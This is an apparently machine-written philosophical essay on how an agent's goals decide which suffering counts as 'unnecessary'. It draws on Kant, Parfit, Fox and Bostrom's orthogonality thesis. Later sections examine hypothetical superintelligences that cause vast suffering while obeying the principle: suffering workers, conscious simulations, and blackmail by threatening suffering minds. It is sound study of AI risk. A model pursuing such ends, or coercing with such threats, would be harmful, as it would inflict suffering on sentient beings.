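# How an agent's other goals determine which suffering counts as gratuitous

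## The principle against unnecessary suffering and the hope that all reasoners share it

The principle against unnecessary suffering is the moral rule that one must not cause suffering without need. Philosophers also call such suffering gratuitous. Utilitarians, Kantians, most religious believers and people with no moral theory accept the rule, and many laws against cruelty to animals are based on it. Some philosophers think that any sufficiently rational being, human or not, would come to accept it. Others doubt that such an agreement would be worth much, because whether suffering is necessary depends on what the agent is trying to achieve.

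### How philosophers have worded it

In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and ethics* (1998), the moral philosopher James Rachels counted the idea that it is wrong to cause suffering "unless there is a sufficient justification" among the most basic moral principles, "shared by virtually everyone". He used this principle to argue that it is wrong to produce or buy factory-farmed meat unless the pleasure of taste justifies torment, because people could easily nourish themselves without eating animals and their only reason for eating them seems to be the taste. The principle does not settle whether that pleasure is a sufficient justification. Rachels left that judgement to his readers and trusted them to agree with him.

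Immanuel Kant had given a narrower version two centuries earlier, in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. As Korsgaard quotes him in *Fellow Creatures* (2004), Kant objected to painful experiments on animals done for "mere speculation" when there was another way to reach the same end. Korsgaard notes that Kant did not make clear whether he meant these two conditions to work together or separately. If they work together, they forbid an experiment only when its purpose is idle curiosity and a painless method would have satisfied the same curiosity. If they work separately, they forbid every painful experiment done out of mere curiosity, and also every avoidable one, whatever its purpose. Only the condition about speculation restricts the experimenter's aims. The condition about other methods takes the aim as given and restricts only the means, as does the word "unnecessary" on its own.

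Kant's reason for the rule is also odd. He thought that people owe this restraint to themselves, not to the animals, because cruelty dulls the sympathy that helps them treat other people well. An agent without sympathy would lose nothing by being cruel, so anyone who hopes all rational beings will accept the rule needs a different argument.

The most familiar wording of the principle, which Stephen Clark discusses in *The Pretext of "Necessary Suffering"*, is that it is wrong to cause unnecessary suffering to an animal. Clark thought people very commonly pay lip-service to this thesis, a less flattering description of the agreement than Rachels's.

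### Why suffering is the favourite candidate

Suffering looks like a more promising basis for a principle all reasoners could share than God, honour, liberty or beauty. People disagree about those, and an intelligent being with a different kind of body and history might not value any of them, but anyone who suffers seems to learn from the experience itself that it is bad. Stuart Rachels (1998) argued along these lines in *Hedonic Value* that a severely painful experience gives its subject evidence that the experience is bad in some way. He also claimed that pain has agent-neutral significance, meaning that it gives everyone, not only the person in pain, a reason to prevent it.

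Thomas Nagel had defended a similar pair of claims before him. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel considered someone who recognises only the reasons that hold at the present moment, and so sees no reason to prepare for a pain he knows is coming. Nagel thought that this person fails to see his own future as equally real, and that people who find no reason in the pain of others make a parallel mistake about other people. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he argued more directly that pain is just as awful when one leaves out whose it is, so anybody has a reason to want it to stop.

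Derek Parfit turned agony into a weapon against a whole family of theories. Parfit (2001) distinguished desire-based theories, on which all practical reasons come from an agent's desires or aims, from value-based theories, on which they come from facts about what is worth achieving. His later book *On What Matters* contains what Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, discusses as the Agony Argument. It has two premises:

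- Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, even if avoiding it would serve none of their present desires.
- Subjective theories, which derive reasons from what the agent cares about, cannot account for this reason.

If both are true, subjective theories are false. Sobel also explains why agony is a better example for Parfit than morality. Many subjectivists readily accept that a person has reason to be moral only if he cares about being moral. It is much harder to accept that he has reason to avoid his own future agony only if he cares about avoiding it.

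Parfit's best-known illustration, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, who cares about the quality of his experiences as other people do, except that he never cares about what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought him irrational even though he makes no factual mistake and knows both how much he will suffer on the Tuesday and that he will be the one suffering.

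Sharon Street disagreed in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". She is a constructivist, so she thinks an agent's reasons depend on what the agent already values. On her view, an agent with perfectly coherent values who gives no weight to some future agony would be extremely strange, but would not be overlooking anything. Part of her strategy is to make people imagine the case properly. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports that she considers a version in which the man's preferences flip at midnight, so that he spends Tuesday regretting the agonising operation he booked for himself. His earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict, and it is no longer obvious that the problem is a failure of reason. Chappell was not persuaded, and thought Parfit's story should be read differently from either of the two ways Street offers.

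The outcome of this dispute matters less than one might think, at least for ordinary sufferers. Parfit held that a sensation counts as agony only because the person who has it dislikes it, and that nobody has a reason for that dislike. Sobel replies that this dislike closely resembles a desire, and an unusually well-informed one, since the person is directly experiencing its object. A subjectivist can therefore agree with Parfit that agony gives reasons. But on this account the reason comes from the sufferer's own dislike, so it does not follow that a second agent, who may never suffer and may care about nobody who does, has a reason too. Showing that this agent has a reason requires something like Nagel's step from one's own pain to anyone's, which is much more controversial than the claim that people have reason to avoid their own agony.

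Some philosophers deny that suffering is always bad. *Attitudes to suffering*, which sets Parfit against Nietzsche, interprets Nietzsche as thinking that people have reason to want suffering to which they can give meaning through growth, and reason not to want suffering that stays brute and uninterpreted. On this view, which is sharply opposed to Parfit's, suffering as such has no fixed value. But Nietzsche, so interpreted, could accept the principle against unnecessary suffering without changing his view, because he would count the suffering that leads to growth as necessary.

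The principle against unnecessary suffering can accommodate value systems as different as Parfit's and Nietzsche's because it leaves most questions of value open. Since that openness makes agreement easy, it is also a reason to be a little suspicious of what the parties have agreed to.

### Minds with other ends

Because human beings want broadly similar things, it is easy to miss how much the principle leaves open. An end is something an agent aims at. It is final if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent wants it for what it leads to. If someone saves money to move closer to her grandchildren, the savings are an instrumental end and the time with her grandchildren is presumably a final one.

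In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that minds in general need not share any of our final ends. He wrote that an artificial mind could have the sole fundamental goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimal places of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. These are alien goals, final ends that no human shares or would come to share on reflection. Bostrom's general claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal.

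The "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold very complex goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a mind with a given goal.

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he uses Parfit's Tuesday man to show how little that includes. The man may be irrational, as Parfit says, but he could still be a superb planner who efficiently moves all his worst suffering to Tuesdays. Likewise, even if there are objective moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp, a highly intelligent agent could lack whatever further faculty is needed to grasp them. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate without a desire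 would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He suggests that a standing desire strong enough to override everything else would suffice.

The opposing hope is moral convergence, the idea that reasoners with different starting points will arrive at the same moral views. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses two versions that start from intelligence itself. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that whatever makes a mind good at other reasoning should also make it good at moral reasoning, so a mind far beyond ours could see that paperclips are not a worthwhile goal. Peter Railton more cautiously suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features may depend on each other, drawing partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, highly intelligent systems would tend to acquire moral abilities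 by default, though not necessarily.

### Believing the principle and being moved by it

Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, so a superintelligence might know more about ethics than anyone alive, and even write the best papers in the field, without caring about ethics. It might also be able to reconsider its goal of making paperclips. But changing that goal would result in fewer paperclips, so while it still has the goal, it has no motive to change it.

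Humans seem to revise their final ends, so Dung needs to explain why machines would differ. He suggests that the human counterpart of a machine's final goal is a basic drive, such as the drive to eat or breathe, which people do not revise. Hunger strikers are an awkward case for this suggestion. He also suggests that humans and AI systems may simply be different. Developers train most current systems with some form of reinforcement learning, in which the system learns to maximise a reward that someone else has specified. The same methods can make systems good at maximising almost any reward. Dung admits that it is an open question whether this holds for the very broad abilities of a superintelligence.

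Olle Häggström offers a bolder argument that tries to link belief to motivation through metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are. He assumes that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it (moral internalism). If all three assumptions hold, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Both realism and internalism have substantial support among metaethicists. In a 2020 survey of philosophers cited by Dung, 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism and 41 per cent towards internalism, though Dung adds that realists are probably more inclined than others to reject internalism.

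But internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Philosophers discuss the amoralist, a person who can say correctly what morality requires but is not at all motivated by it. Internalists usually accept that such people exist, but deny that the amoralist is really judging that she ought to act. Perhaps she is only reporting what other people think she ought to do. If a machine declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist may likewise conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, is not comforting.

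So internalism cannot guarantee that a clever agent will behave well. A rule against unnecessary suffering does not protect anyone from an agent that believes the rule but isn't motivated to follow it. Railton's suggestion could still be true, because it is an empirical guess about how minds develop, and nobody yet knows whether it holds for minds very unlike ours.

### Full and partial convergence

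In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to see correctly what a good future consists in and care enough to try to bring it about. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. The motivation they mean is a desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better, doesn't have this motivation.

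With partial convergence, only some people arrive at the right view, or people are only partly motivated to promote the good, so a very good future depends on trade and compromise. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the more likely route to such a future. A surprising number of their early readers were more hopeful and believed that, under the right conditions, even a global dictator would work out what is valuable and bring it about.

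The two Forethought authors give several reasons for doubting that today's moral agreement will grow into full agreement. Much of today's agreement concerns goods such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any final end. A hedonist and someone who thinks that welfare consists in satisfied preferences can both support better hospitals. But if each had the technology to produce exactly the life they think best, the hedonist might aim at an undifferentiated bliss in which the other sees hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a revelation after intense pressure from the US government. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their agreement now is poor evidence that they would still agree after much more of it. The authors compare them to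 two walkers who set out from the same spot and are close together after ten metres, but may not be after a hundred miles.

These are good reasons to doubt that everyone will agree on the best future. They are weaker against the principle of avoiding unnecessary suffering, which requires far less agreement. Two agents could pursue radically different futures and both still object to pointless suffering. An agent need not care about doing what is best in general. It could have a lasting aversion to causing unnecessary suffering alongside its other goals.

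The hope is then at least coherent, even if nobody has shown that reason alone would fulfil it. But if every powerful agent, whatever else it wanted, sincerely accepted the principle against unnecessary suffering and never broke it, how much suffering would that rule out?

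## What it means for suffering to be necessary for an end

One of the senses of "necessary" that Aristotle lists in *Metaphysics* fits the rule well. In this sense, a condition is necessary if some good cannot come about without it, or if we cannot get rid of some evil without it. For example, a sick man has to drink medicine to be cured, and a man may have to sail to Aegina to get his money. Each needs to act because he has a goal, and if the second man gives up on the money, he no longer needs to sail.

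Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, called a command hypothetical if it tells people what to do as a means to something else they want, and categorical if it does not depend on any further end. He thought that anyone who wills an end and acts rationally also wills the indispensable means within their power. This holds whether or not the end is good. A physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing him are "of equal worth" in that each set achieves its aim perfectly. A hypothetical command no longer applies to someone who gives up the end.

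People who accept the principle against unnecessary suffering usually think it binds everyone categorically, whether or not they want to be kind. But what it forbids in a particular case depends on what some aim requires, which is a hypothetical matter. Kant's poisoner, for example, could obey the principle by choosing a painless poison that kills just as surely.

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1963) set out the reasoning as a short inference in *‘Good’ and ‘Must’*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness*. You want q, and you will not get q unless you do p, so you must do p. For example, a man who wants to live in an empty hut has to heat it. The premise connecting p and q is a fact of cause and effect that holds whether or not anyone wants q, but the "must" follows only if somebody does.

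Von Wright also distinguished productive means, which bring the end about, from necessary means, without which the end will not come about. Suppose a man is running down the street to catch a train. Running is a productive means, but an onlooker may still wonder why he didn't take a taxi. If there was no taxi, or he had no money for one, running was the only means, so he had to run. Even then he could decide he would rather be late than run. He would still be glad if a god set him down at the station, but catching the train would no longer be an end of his action, and he would no longer have to do anything to catch it.

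If someone says they had to run to arrive on time, we can ask whether they could have taken a taxi and whether being late would have been so bad. Similarly, if someone says that suffering was necessary for an end, we can ask whether the end could have been achieved without it and whether failing to achieve the end would have been so bad. People who call suffering "unnecessary" do not always have the same question in mind.

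### Three readings

When people call suffering necessary, they may mean any of the following:

- Only means: the agent had no other way to reach the end.
- Gentlest means: no way of causing less suffering would have served the end as well.
- Justified: all things considered, the agent was right to cause the suffering.

The only-means reading is the closest to von Wright's inference, but it gives strange results when there are several painful ways to reach an end. Suppose two painful drugs each cure a disease and nothing else does. Neither drug is the only means, so whichever one the doctor picks, its pain counts as unnecessary, although the patient cannot get well without pain. The reading could be revised to count suffering as necessary whenever the end requires some suffering or other. But then, if no cure is completely painless, the pain of a brutal treatment counts as necessary just as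 the pain of a mild one does.

The gentlest-means reading avoids both problems because it compares amounts of suffering. It rules out the more painful drug if the milder one works as well, and allows the milder one. Kant applies the same condition to painful experiments, objecting to them when there is another way to reach the same end.

*Practical Reasoning And Multi-Party Deliberation* (2014) makes a similar division in its analysis of arguments of the form "we should do X, because X leads to Y, and Y is desirable". Such an argument can rely on X being a necessary means, the best means, or one that is good enough. Someone who will accept any means that is good enough has more options, and so a better chance of finding one that causes little suffering.

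### The emptiness objection

If "necessary" means justified, the principle forbids only causing suffering without justification, which is already wrong. Someone who thought that more paperclips justified any amount of agony could accept the principle without changing their plans.

On this reading, the principle still has some content, because it implies that suffering needs a justification. Hurnik and Lehman, in *Unnecessary Suffering*, point out that denying the principle would imply that people can do whatever they want with animals. But the requirement is easy to meet if each agent may decide what counts as a justification.

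This could explain why everybody accepts the principle, at least in James Rachels's version, which is almost word for word the justified reading. The philosopher Michael Allen Fox draws roughly this conclusion about animal research in *On the "Necessary Suffering" of Nonhuman Animals* (1997). He quotes the legal scholar Gary Francione's remark that hardly anyone disagrees with the rule against unnecessary suffering, and argues that "necessary" and "unnecessary" are meaningless in this context.

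Fox had once relied on the distinction himself. In a 1986 book defending animal experiments, he defined necessary suffering as whatever suffering is required to obtain a particular statistically significant result within an ethically acceptable experiment. This looks circular, since many people would say that an experiment is acceptable only if it causes no unnecessary suffering. To avoid the circularity, Fox settled acceptability beforehand. He assumed that humans may in general use animals for their own ends, and he left a review committee to judge each experiment. He counted suffering as unnecessary if it was preventable (the experiment was badly designed) or excessive (it brought no important benefit). Preventable suffering fails the gentlest-means test, but whether suffering is excessive depends on what the result is worth.

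By 1997 Fox had given up this defence. He now called it "circular and absurd" to reason that because X is necessary and X involves making animals suffer, their suffering is necessary. This reasoning is not obviously circular. If X is necessary and cannot be done without the suffering, the necessity carries over to the suffering, as it does in Kant and von Wright. The weak point is the claim that X is necessary, which researchers may never have defended.

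Fox considers the distinction between necessary and unnecessary suffering empty because one group bears all the harms of research while another gets the benefits. That may well be unjust, but an unjust distinction can still have a clear meaning. He also concludes that all the suffering humans cause animals is unnecessary, which could hardly be true if the word meant nothing. He probably means that none of it is justified.

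People who hold the principle agree about a few cases, such as burning a cat for fun, but disagree about meat, fur, hunting and animal experiments. This could be because the principle is empty, as the objection claims, or because it definitely requires the gentlest means to an end but the people who hold it have different ends.

### A definition and four plans

The gentlest-means reading can take an exact form. Suffering in a plan is gratuitous relative to an end if another available plan serves the end at least as well with less suffering. To find out how much of it is gratuitous, take all the available plans that serve the end at least as well as this one, and pick the one with the least suffering. The suffering in that plan is the necessary amount, and anything above it is gratuitous. If V(p) is how well plan p serves the end and S(p) is the suffering it causes, then

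gratuitous suffering in p = S(p) − the smallest S(q) among available plans q with V(q) ≥ V(p).

The result can never be negative, since p is one of the plans in the comparison. It depends on which plans are available, so a surgeon operating before the discovery of anaesthetics did not cause gratuitous pain by not using them.

Suppose an agent can choose between four plans for running a factory. Plan A yields an output of 100 and causes 1,000,000 units of suffering. Plan B yields slightly less and causes almost no suffering. Plan C yields as much as A but causes more suffering. Plan D is to do nothing. The last three columns show how much of each plan's suffering is gratuitous for each of three agents.

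| Plan | Output | Suffering | Agent that maximises output | Agent content with 99 | Agent that does not value output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
| B | 99.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 100 | 1,200,000 | 200,000 | 1,199,990 | 1,200,000 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan A causes the same million units of suffering to the same victims whichever agent carries it out, but the agent's goals determine how much of it is gratuitous. For the maximiser, none of it is, because the only other plan that does at least as well is C, which is worse for the sufferers. For the agent content with 99, plan B is as good as A, so only 10 units are necessary and the other 999,990 are gratuitous. The agent that doesn't value output could just as well do nothing, so the whole million is gratuitous.

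The principle forbids only plan C. The maximiser could choose B or D without causing any gratuitous suffering, but it chooses A because it wants the extra 0.1 of output, even though this causes 999,990 more units of suffering. Whether that trade-off is reasonable depends on the agent's weight on suffering, meaning how much of its other ends it would give up to prevent one unit of suffering. The definition does not specify this weight.

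### Why a maximiser finds so little to remove

An agent that maximises one end above all else chooses the available plan that serves that end best. Some of the suffering in that plan is gratuitous only if another available plan serves the end equally well with less suffering. If no other plan serves the end as well, none of the suffering is gratuitous, however much there is.

Exact ties are probably rare when the end is open-ended and the agent measures it finely. Sparing someone pain usually takes resources, such as drugs, time or computing power, that a maximiser could have used to increase its output. If the gentler plan yields even one paperclip fewer, the plans are not tied. Sometimes sparing pain increases output, perhaps because frightened animals grow more slowly, but then the maximiser would have spared the pain anyway.

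Clark made a similar complaint in *The Pretext of "Necessary Suffering"*, writing that when people define necessity by activities they never question, the rule at most forbids technical incompetence. This is slightly too harsh, because the rule also forbids plan C, which is not incompetent by the factory's own standard. Plan C produces as much as plan A, so a maximiser indifferent to suffering would have no preference between them. The principle makes a difference of 200,000 units of suffering in this case, but only because the two outputs are exactly equal.

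A maximiser's best plan may contain no suffering, but if it contains a lot, the principle will rarely reduce it.

### Dentistry, fur and experiments

If a dentist has an anaesthetic and drills without it, the patient's pain is unnecessary on all three readings, at least if the patient wanted the anaesthetic. If she uses it, any soreness that remains is necessary on the gentlest-means reading, and nearly everyone accepts it. But if she wants to maximise her profits and cannot recover the cost of the anaesthetic from the patient, drilling without it is necessary for her end. Nobody would accept this as an excuse, because people judge a dentist's work by their own end, the good of the patient's teeth, rather than by hers.

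It is harder to say whether the suffering caused by making fur coats is necessary, because people disagree about what a fur coat is for. If the end is to keep warm, a synthetic coat may serve it as well, and then the mink's suffering is gratuitous. If the end is to own a real mink coat, a synthetic one doesn't serve it. Some of the suffering may still be gratuitous, because there may be gentler ways to keep and kill the animals, but the rest is necessary.

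Francione (2007), in *Theory of Animal Rights*, says that wearing fur is certainly not necessary. He argues that a ban on unnecessary suffering must at least rule out suffering inflicted for pleasure, amusement or convenience, and that sport hunting therefore cannot be necessary "by definition". That is true only if the definition already excludes pleasure as an end. Excluding it may be right, but this needs its own argument. According to The New Republic's *Slaughterhouse Jive*, Francione thinks people suffer from "moral schizophrenia" about animals, because they accept a ban on unnecessary suffering and then cause a great deal of it. Another possible explanation is that they count the pleasure of wearing fur among the relevant ends, in which case they can consistently accept the ban and wear fur.

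Clark's discussion of meat shows that whether suffering is necessary depends on how the end is described. People do not need to kill animals to eat. Even if they insist on eating flesh, they do not need to make animals suffer, and Clark seriously suggests that they could cook the victims of car accidents. The suffering in factory farms is necessary only if the end is for people to keep eating as much meat as they do now without attending to the animals' welfare.

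Under the definition, each requirement added to an end removes some plans from the comparison, so the smallest amount of suffering among the remaining plans can stay the same or rise, but it cannot fall. In the extreme case, an agent's end is to carry out exactly the plan it has, and all the suffering in that plan is then necessary. Clark gives the example of a farmer who wants to run his farm with as little care and attention as possible. Even the suffering his carelessness causes is necessary for that end. Clark concludes that the principle means nothing unless the ends we use to calculate necessity have some weight.

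Animal experiments are difficult even when the end is serious. Fox mentions research into the mechanisms of pain, which scientists may carry out without anaesthesia if the drug would suppress the nerve responses they are studying. No gentler method serves this end as well, because the animal's pain is part of what they want to observe. The gentlest-means reading therefore permits the experiment, provided it causes no more pain than it needs to. An opponent has to say that the knowledge isn't worth the pain, or that nobody may do this to an animal for any knowledge, and both objections go beyond comparing means. The Canadian guidelines that Fox discusses combine a comparison of means with absolute bans. They prohibit a few procedures outright, including burning or beating unanaesthetised animals, and permit some others once researchers have considered the alternatives and found them inadequate.

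### What it takes to serve an end

The definition also assumes that we know what it is for one plan to serve an end as well as another, which is less simple than it looks. Bostrom argues that almost any superintelligent agent would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, whatever its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin says he thinks this argument depends on an account of what it is for an action to promote a goal, and that nobody has supplied one.

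If promoting a goal means making it more likely, we have to specify what it is more likely than. Suppose Artie will get a job if he emails either the head of department or the dean, and that he will email the dean if he doesn't email the head. Emailing the head guarantees him the job, but doesn't make it more likely than if he hadn't emailed the head. Comparing the chances before and after the action also gives the wrong result. In another of Sharadin's examples, Artie has a 95 per cent chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes sporadically and almost none if he never publishes. He will very probably publish regularly, so his chance at the outset is about 91 per cent. Publishing sporadically would then count as a setback to his hopes of tenure, which is absurd when the alternative might be not publishing at all.

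Sharadin's solution is to make promotion contrastive. Doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given the first action than given the second. He uses a man called Brett to show the danger of leaving out the "rather than" part. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people rather than eating poison, but this is no reason to fear him unless he is likely to face that choice. People who defend painful research sometimes leave out the same part. Testing a drug on animals may well make it safer than not testing it at all would, but it doesn't follow that animal tests make it safer than some gentler kind of test would.

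The definition of gratuitous suffering already compares plans with one another, so it needs a standard of comparison but not a baseline. Besides the chance of success, Sharadin considers accounts based on fit, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the goal. If someone wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world where she has counted 99 per cent of them fits her goal better than one where she has counted half.

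These standards can disagree completely. Suppose the factory's owner wants an output of at least 101, which none of the four plans can deliver. If we go by the chance of success, all four plans have no chance, so all one million units of suffering in plan A are gratuitous. If we go by fit, plan A comes closer to the goal than plan B does, so none of that suffering is gratuitous.

Even a modest goal can make suffering necessary if the agent wants the best possible chance of reaching it. Sharadin argues that many goals give an agent no reason to pursue extreme resources. For example, he says, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. But this relies on the two chances being exactly equal, and they aren't if the price might have risen above a dollar. The same problem arises for the agent content with 99. If plan A has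 a 99.99 per cent chance of reaching 99 and plan B has a 99.98 per cent chance, and the agent wants the best possible chance, B no longer serves its end as well as A. If C does no better than A, all of the suffering in A is necessary again, for an additional one in ten thousand chance of success.

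## How an agent with alien goals can accept the principle and still cause vast suffering

In the factory example, the agent that maximised output caused a million units of suffering without breaking the principle. The example generalises into an argument with four premises:

1. The agent accepts the principle against unnecessary suffering and always acts on it.
2. It judges whether suffering is necessary by its own ends.
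3. The principle does not restrict what those ends may be.
4. For some ends it could have, every plan that serves them best involves vast suffering.

If all four are true, an agent could obey the principle perfectly and still cause vast suffering.

Under the first premise, the agent is what the optimists hoped for, because it professes the rule sincerely and, unlike the amoralist, is moved by it. The second premise relies on the gentlest-means reading of "necessary", not the justified one. The third is true of the principle as usually worded, though someone could add restrictions. The fourth needs the words "every plan" because if even one of the best plans were painless, the agent would have to choose it. It also assumes that a capable agent could have such ends, as the orthogonality thesis allows.

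An agent that wants suffering for its own sake would make the fourth premise trivially true. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) mentions Allan Gibbard's objection to Korsgaard's view that consistent agency is enough to make someone moral. Gibbard thought that a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering seems possible. A plan with less suffering always serves this Caligula's end less well, so none of the suffering he causes is gratuitous. But it would be strange to say that he accepts the principle, even though he never breaks it. The argument is more interesting if the agent causes suffering only as a means or a side effect.

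This argument shows only that such an agent is possible. The fourth premise would be true even if just one goal in a billion required vast suffering, in which case the risk could be very small. To show that the danger is likely, one would also have to show that powerful agents will probably have such goals, and that painful plans will often serve those goals better than painless ones.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk as a risk of severe suffering on a scale far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. It cites estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. In a population that large, the suffering would be vast even if only a small fraction of the minds were miserable.

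### Workers, simulations and threats

An agent that only wants paperclips might still cause suffering if it needs workers. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and Sotala and Gloor think it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that built robots or software agents to work for it might therefore make them able to feel pain, if this was the most efficient way to get them to do their jobs. But evolution could only modify existing animals, so a designer who can start from scratch might find a better method.

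The workers might not get much pleasure in return. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson has suggested that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as the urge to escape when afraid. Positive ones like joy instead encourage open-ended play, which builds an individual's skills and resources. If she is right, a superintelligence running a command economy might give its workers fear but not joy, because it would have little use for workers with resources of their own.

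In *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik describes an AI that wants to make progress in string theory and sets up many research teams inside itself, which compete for computing power by producing good results. These teams might be enough like agents to deserve moral concern. The AI could reward their discoveries with pleasure, or it could keep them in discomfort and reward them with temporary relief. Tomasik calls the painful design "gradients of agony", in contrast to the "gradients of bliss" proposed by the philosopher David Pearce. He thinks that if the two designs work about equally well, humane concerns could affect which one gets built.

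If a blissful design and an agonized one did exactly the same job, the principle against unnecessary suffering would require the blissful one. But if agony led to slightly better physics, an agent that wanted the best possible physics could choose the agonized design without violating the principle.

Competition could have the same effect without any one agent in charge. Bostrom considers a future in which most minds are uploads, software copies of human brains, and work constantly. He points out that anxious or unhappy uploads might be more productive than happy ones, and imagines one running uphill on a treadmill with no break for the 49 years until it dies. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on the economy happening to reward what is good for the workers.

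An agent might also create minds to study them. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence could learn about human psychology by simulating people in enough detail to make them conscious, putting them in various situations and destroying them afterwards. It could also simulate the history of life on Earth to work out whether it should expect to meet other civilisations, which might repeat all the suffering of wild animals. If a cruder simulation with no conscious minds would answer the question as well, the principle requires the agent to use it. But if the agent wants the most accurate answer possible, leaving out the minds may make the answer worse. Fox's example of research into pain without anaesthesia is similar.

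Finally, an agent could mistreat minds, or threaten to, in order to blackmail someone who cares about them. The suffering is useful to the agent because the blackmailed party wants to prevent it. The principle requires the agent to bluff if that would work as well, but a bluff won't work if the other party can check. Sotala and Gloor point out that if an AI were given the goal of reducing suffering in the hope of making it safer, other superintelligences would have an incentive to create large amounts of suffering in order to coerce it.

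These cases are speculative, and they don't show that the best plan for making paperclips, for example, would involve suffering. But they describe ways suffering could be useful to an agent that has no interest in it, and the fourth premise holds if even one of them is possible.

### An agent that minds suffering

Most of the agents in these examples are indifferent to suffering, so they don't accept the principle. An indifferent factory owner, for example, would have no reason to prefer plan A to plan C. These agents help show which goals might require suffering, but judging the principle's value requires an example of an agent that accepts it.

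Sotala and Gloor give the example of a superintelligence whose goal is something like classical utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest possible surplus of happiness over suffering. Other things being equal, it would prefer less suffering, so it has a sincere reason to follow the principle. But it also wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and Bostrom has estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second that space colonisation is delayed. If the superintelligence took this estimate literally, and could start colonising sooner with robots that suffer than with painless ones, it might build the ones that suffer.

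Suppose that a miserable life is as bad as a happy life is good, and that all the potential lives would be happy. Then a delay of ten microseconds is as great a loss as the lifelong misery of a billion workers. If designing a painless worker takes any longer than that, the superintelligence will think it isn't worth the delay.

The agent cares about suffering even when something else is at stake. If there were 10^20 miserable workers instead of a billion, it would accept a delay of up to a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to spare them. The weight it gives suffering is fair by its own standard, since it counts a unit of suffering as exactly as important as a unit of happiness. It still causes vast suffering because a delay would sacrifice so much else that it values.

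Classical utilitarian goals are not alien. Some human philosophers hold them, and the argument applies to those philosophers too if they have the power and accept the estimate. Sotala and Gloor point out that a classical utilitarian could accept astronomical suffering, and even a period in which most lives are miserable, but not a future in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live. A paperclip maximiser that follows the principle has no such limit.

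One can object to the way the example counts potential lives. Many people think it matters more to help people who exist than to create happy new ones, and that nobody loses anything by never being born. On that view, a second's delay does very little harm, and avoiding it probably doesn't justify the workers' suffering. The superintelligence might also care about cooperating with people who have other values, many of whom would object to the robots. Sotala and Gloor list the case under "uncooperativeness" for this reason. But both replies change the agent's goals, and an agent can accept the principle against unnecessary suffering without adopting these new ones.

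### Three species and their pain

Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is about three species that disagree over which pain is worth having. He wrote it partly to illustrate points about naturalistic metaethics, the attempt to explain morality as part of the natural world. In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the crew of a human spaceship meets a crystalline species they call the Babyeaters, whose members eat their own children. The children can talk, and they protest and scream as their parents eat them. The parents love their children and think it noble to overcome this love.

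The practice once served a purpose humans could understand. A Babyeater could have a hundred children, but there was food for only about one, and the rest would have starved later. The ship's expert on alien psychology believes that tribes which thinned out their children did better, that they punished merciful parents as traitors, and that the species' whole moral sense grew out of these habits. The Babyeater word for "good" literally means "to eat children". When the Babyeaters developed advanced technology, they could have modified themselves to bear only one child, but they chose not to because they regarded the winnowing as the central truth of life.

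The children's suffering was necessary to keep the population within its food supply until the technology existed, and became gratuitous for that purpose afterwards. But it was still necessary for making the sacrifice. The Babyeaters' ancestors had needed the sacrifice to survive, and at some point the Babyeaters had come to want it for its own sake. A Babyeater could therefore sincerely accept the principle against unnecessary suffering and go on eating children.

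The principle might still require the parent to kill the child before eating it. According to the ship's engineer, a child's brain resists digestion and takes about a month to die, probably in a lot of pain. The parent must kill the child first if doing so would make the sacrifice no less noble, but not if dying in this way is part of the sacrifice.

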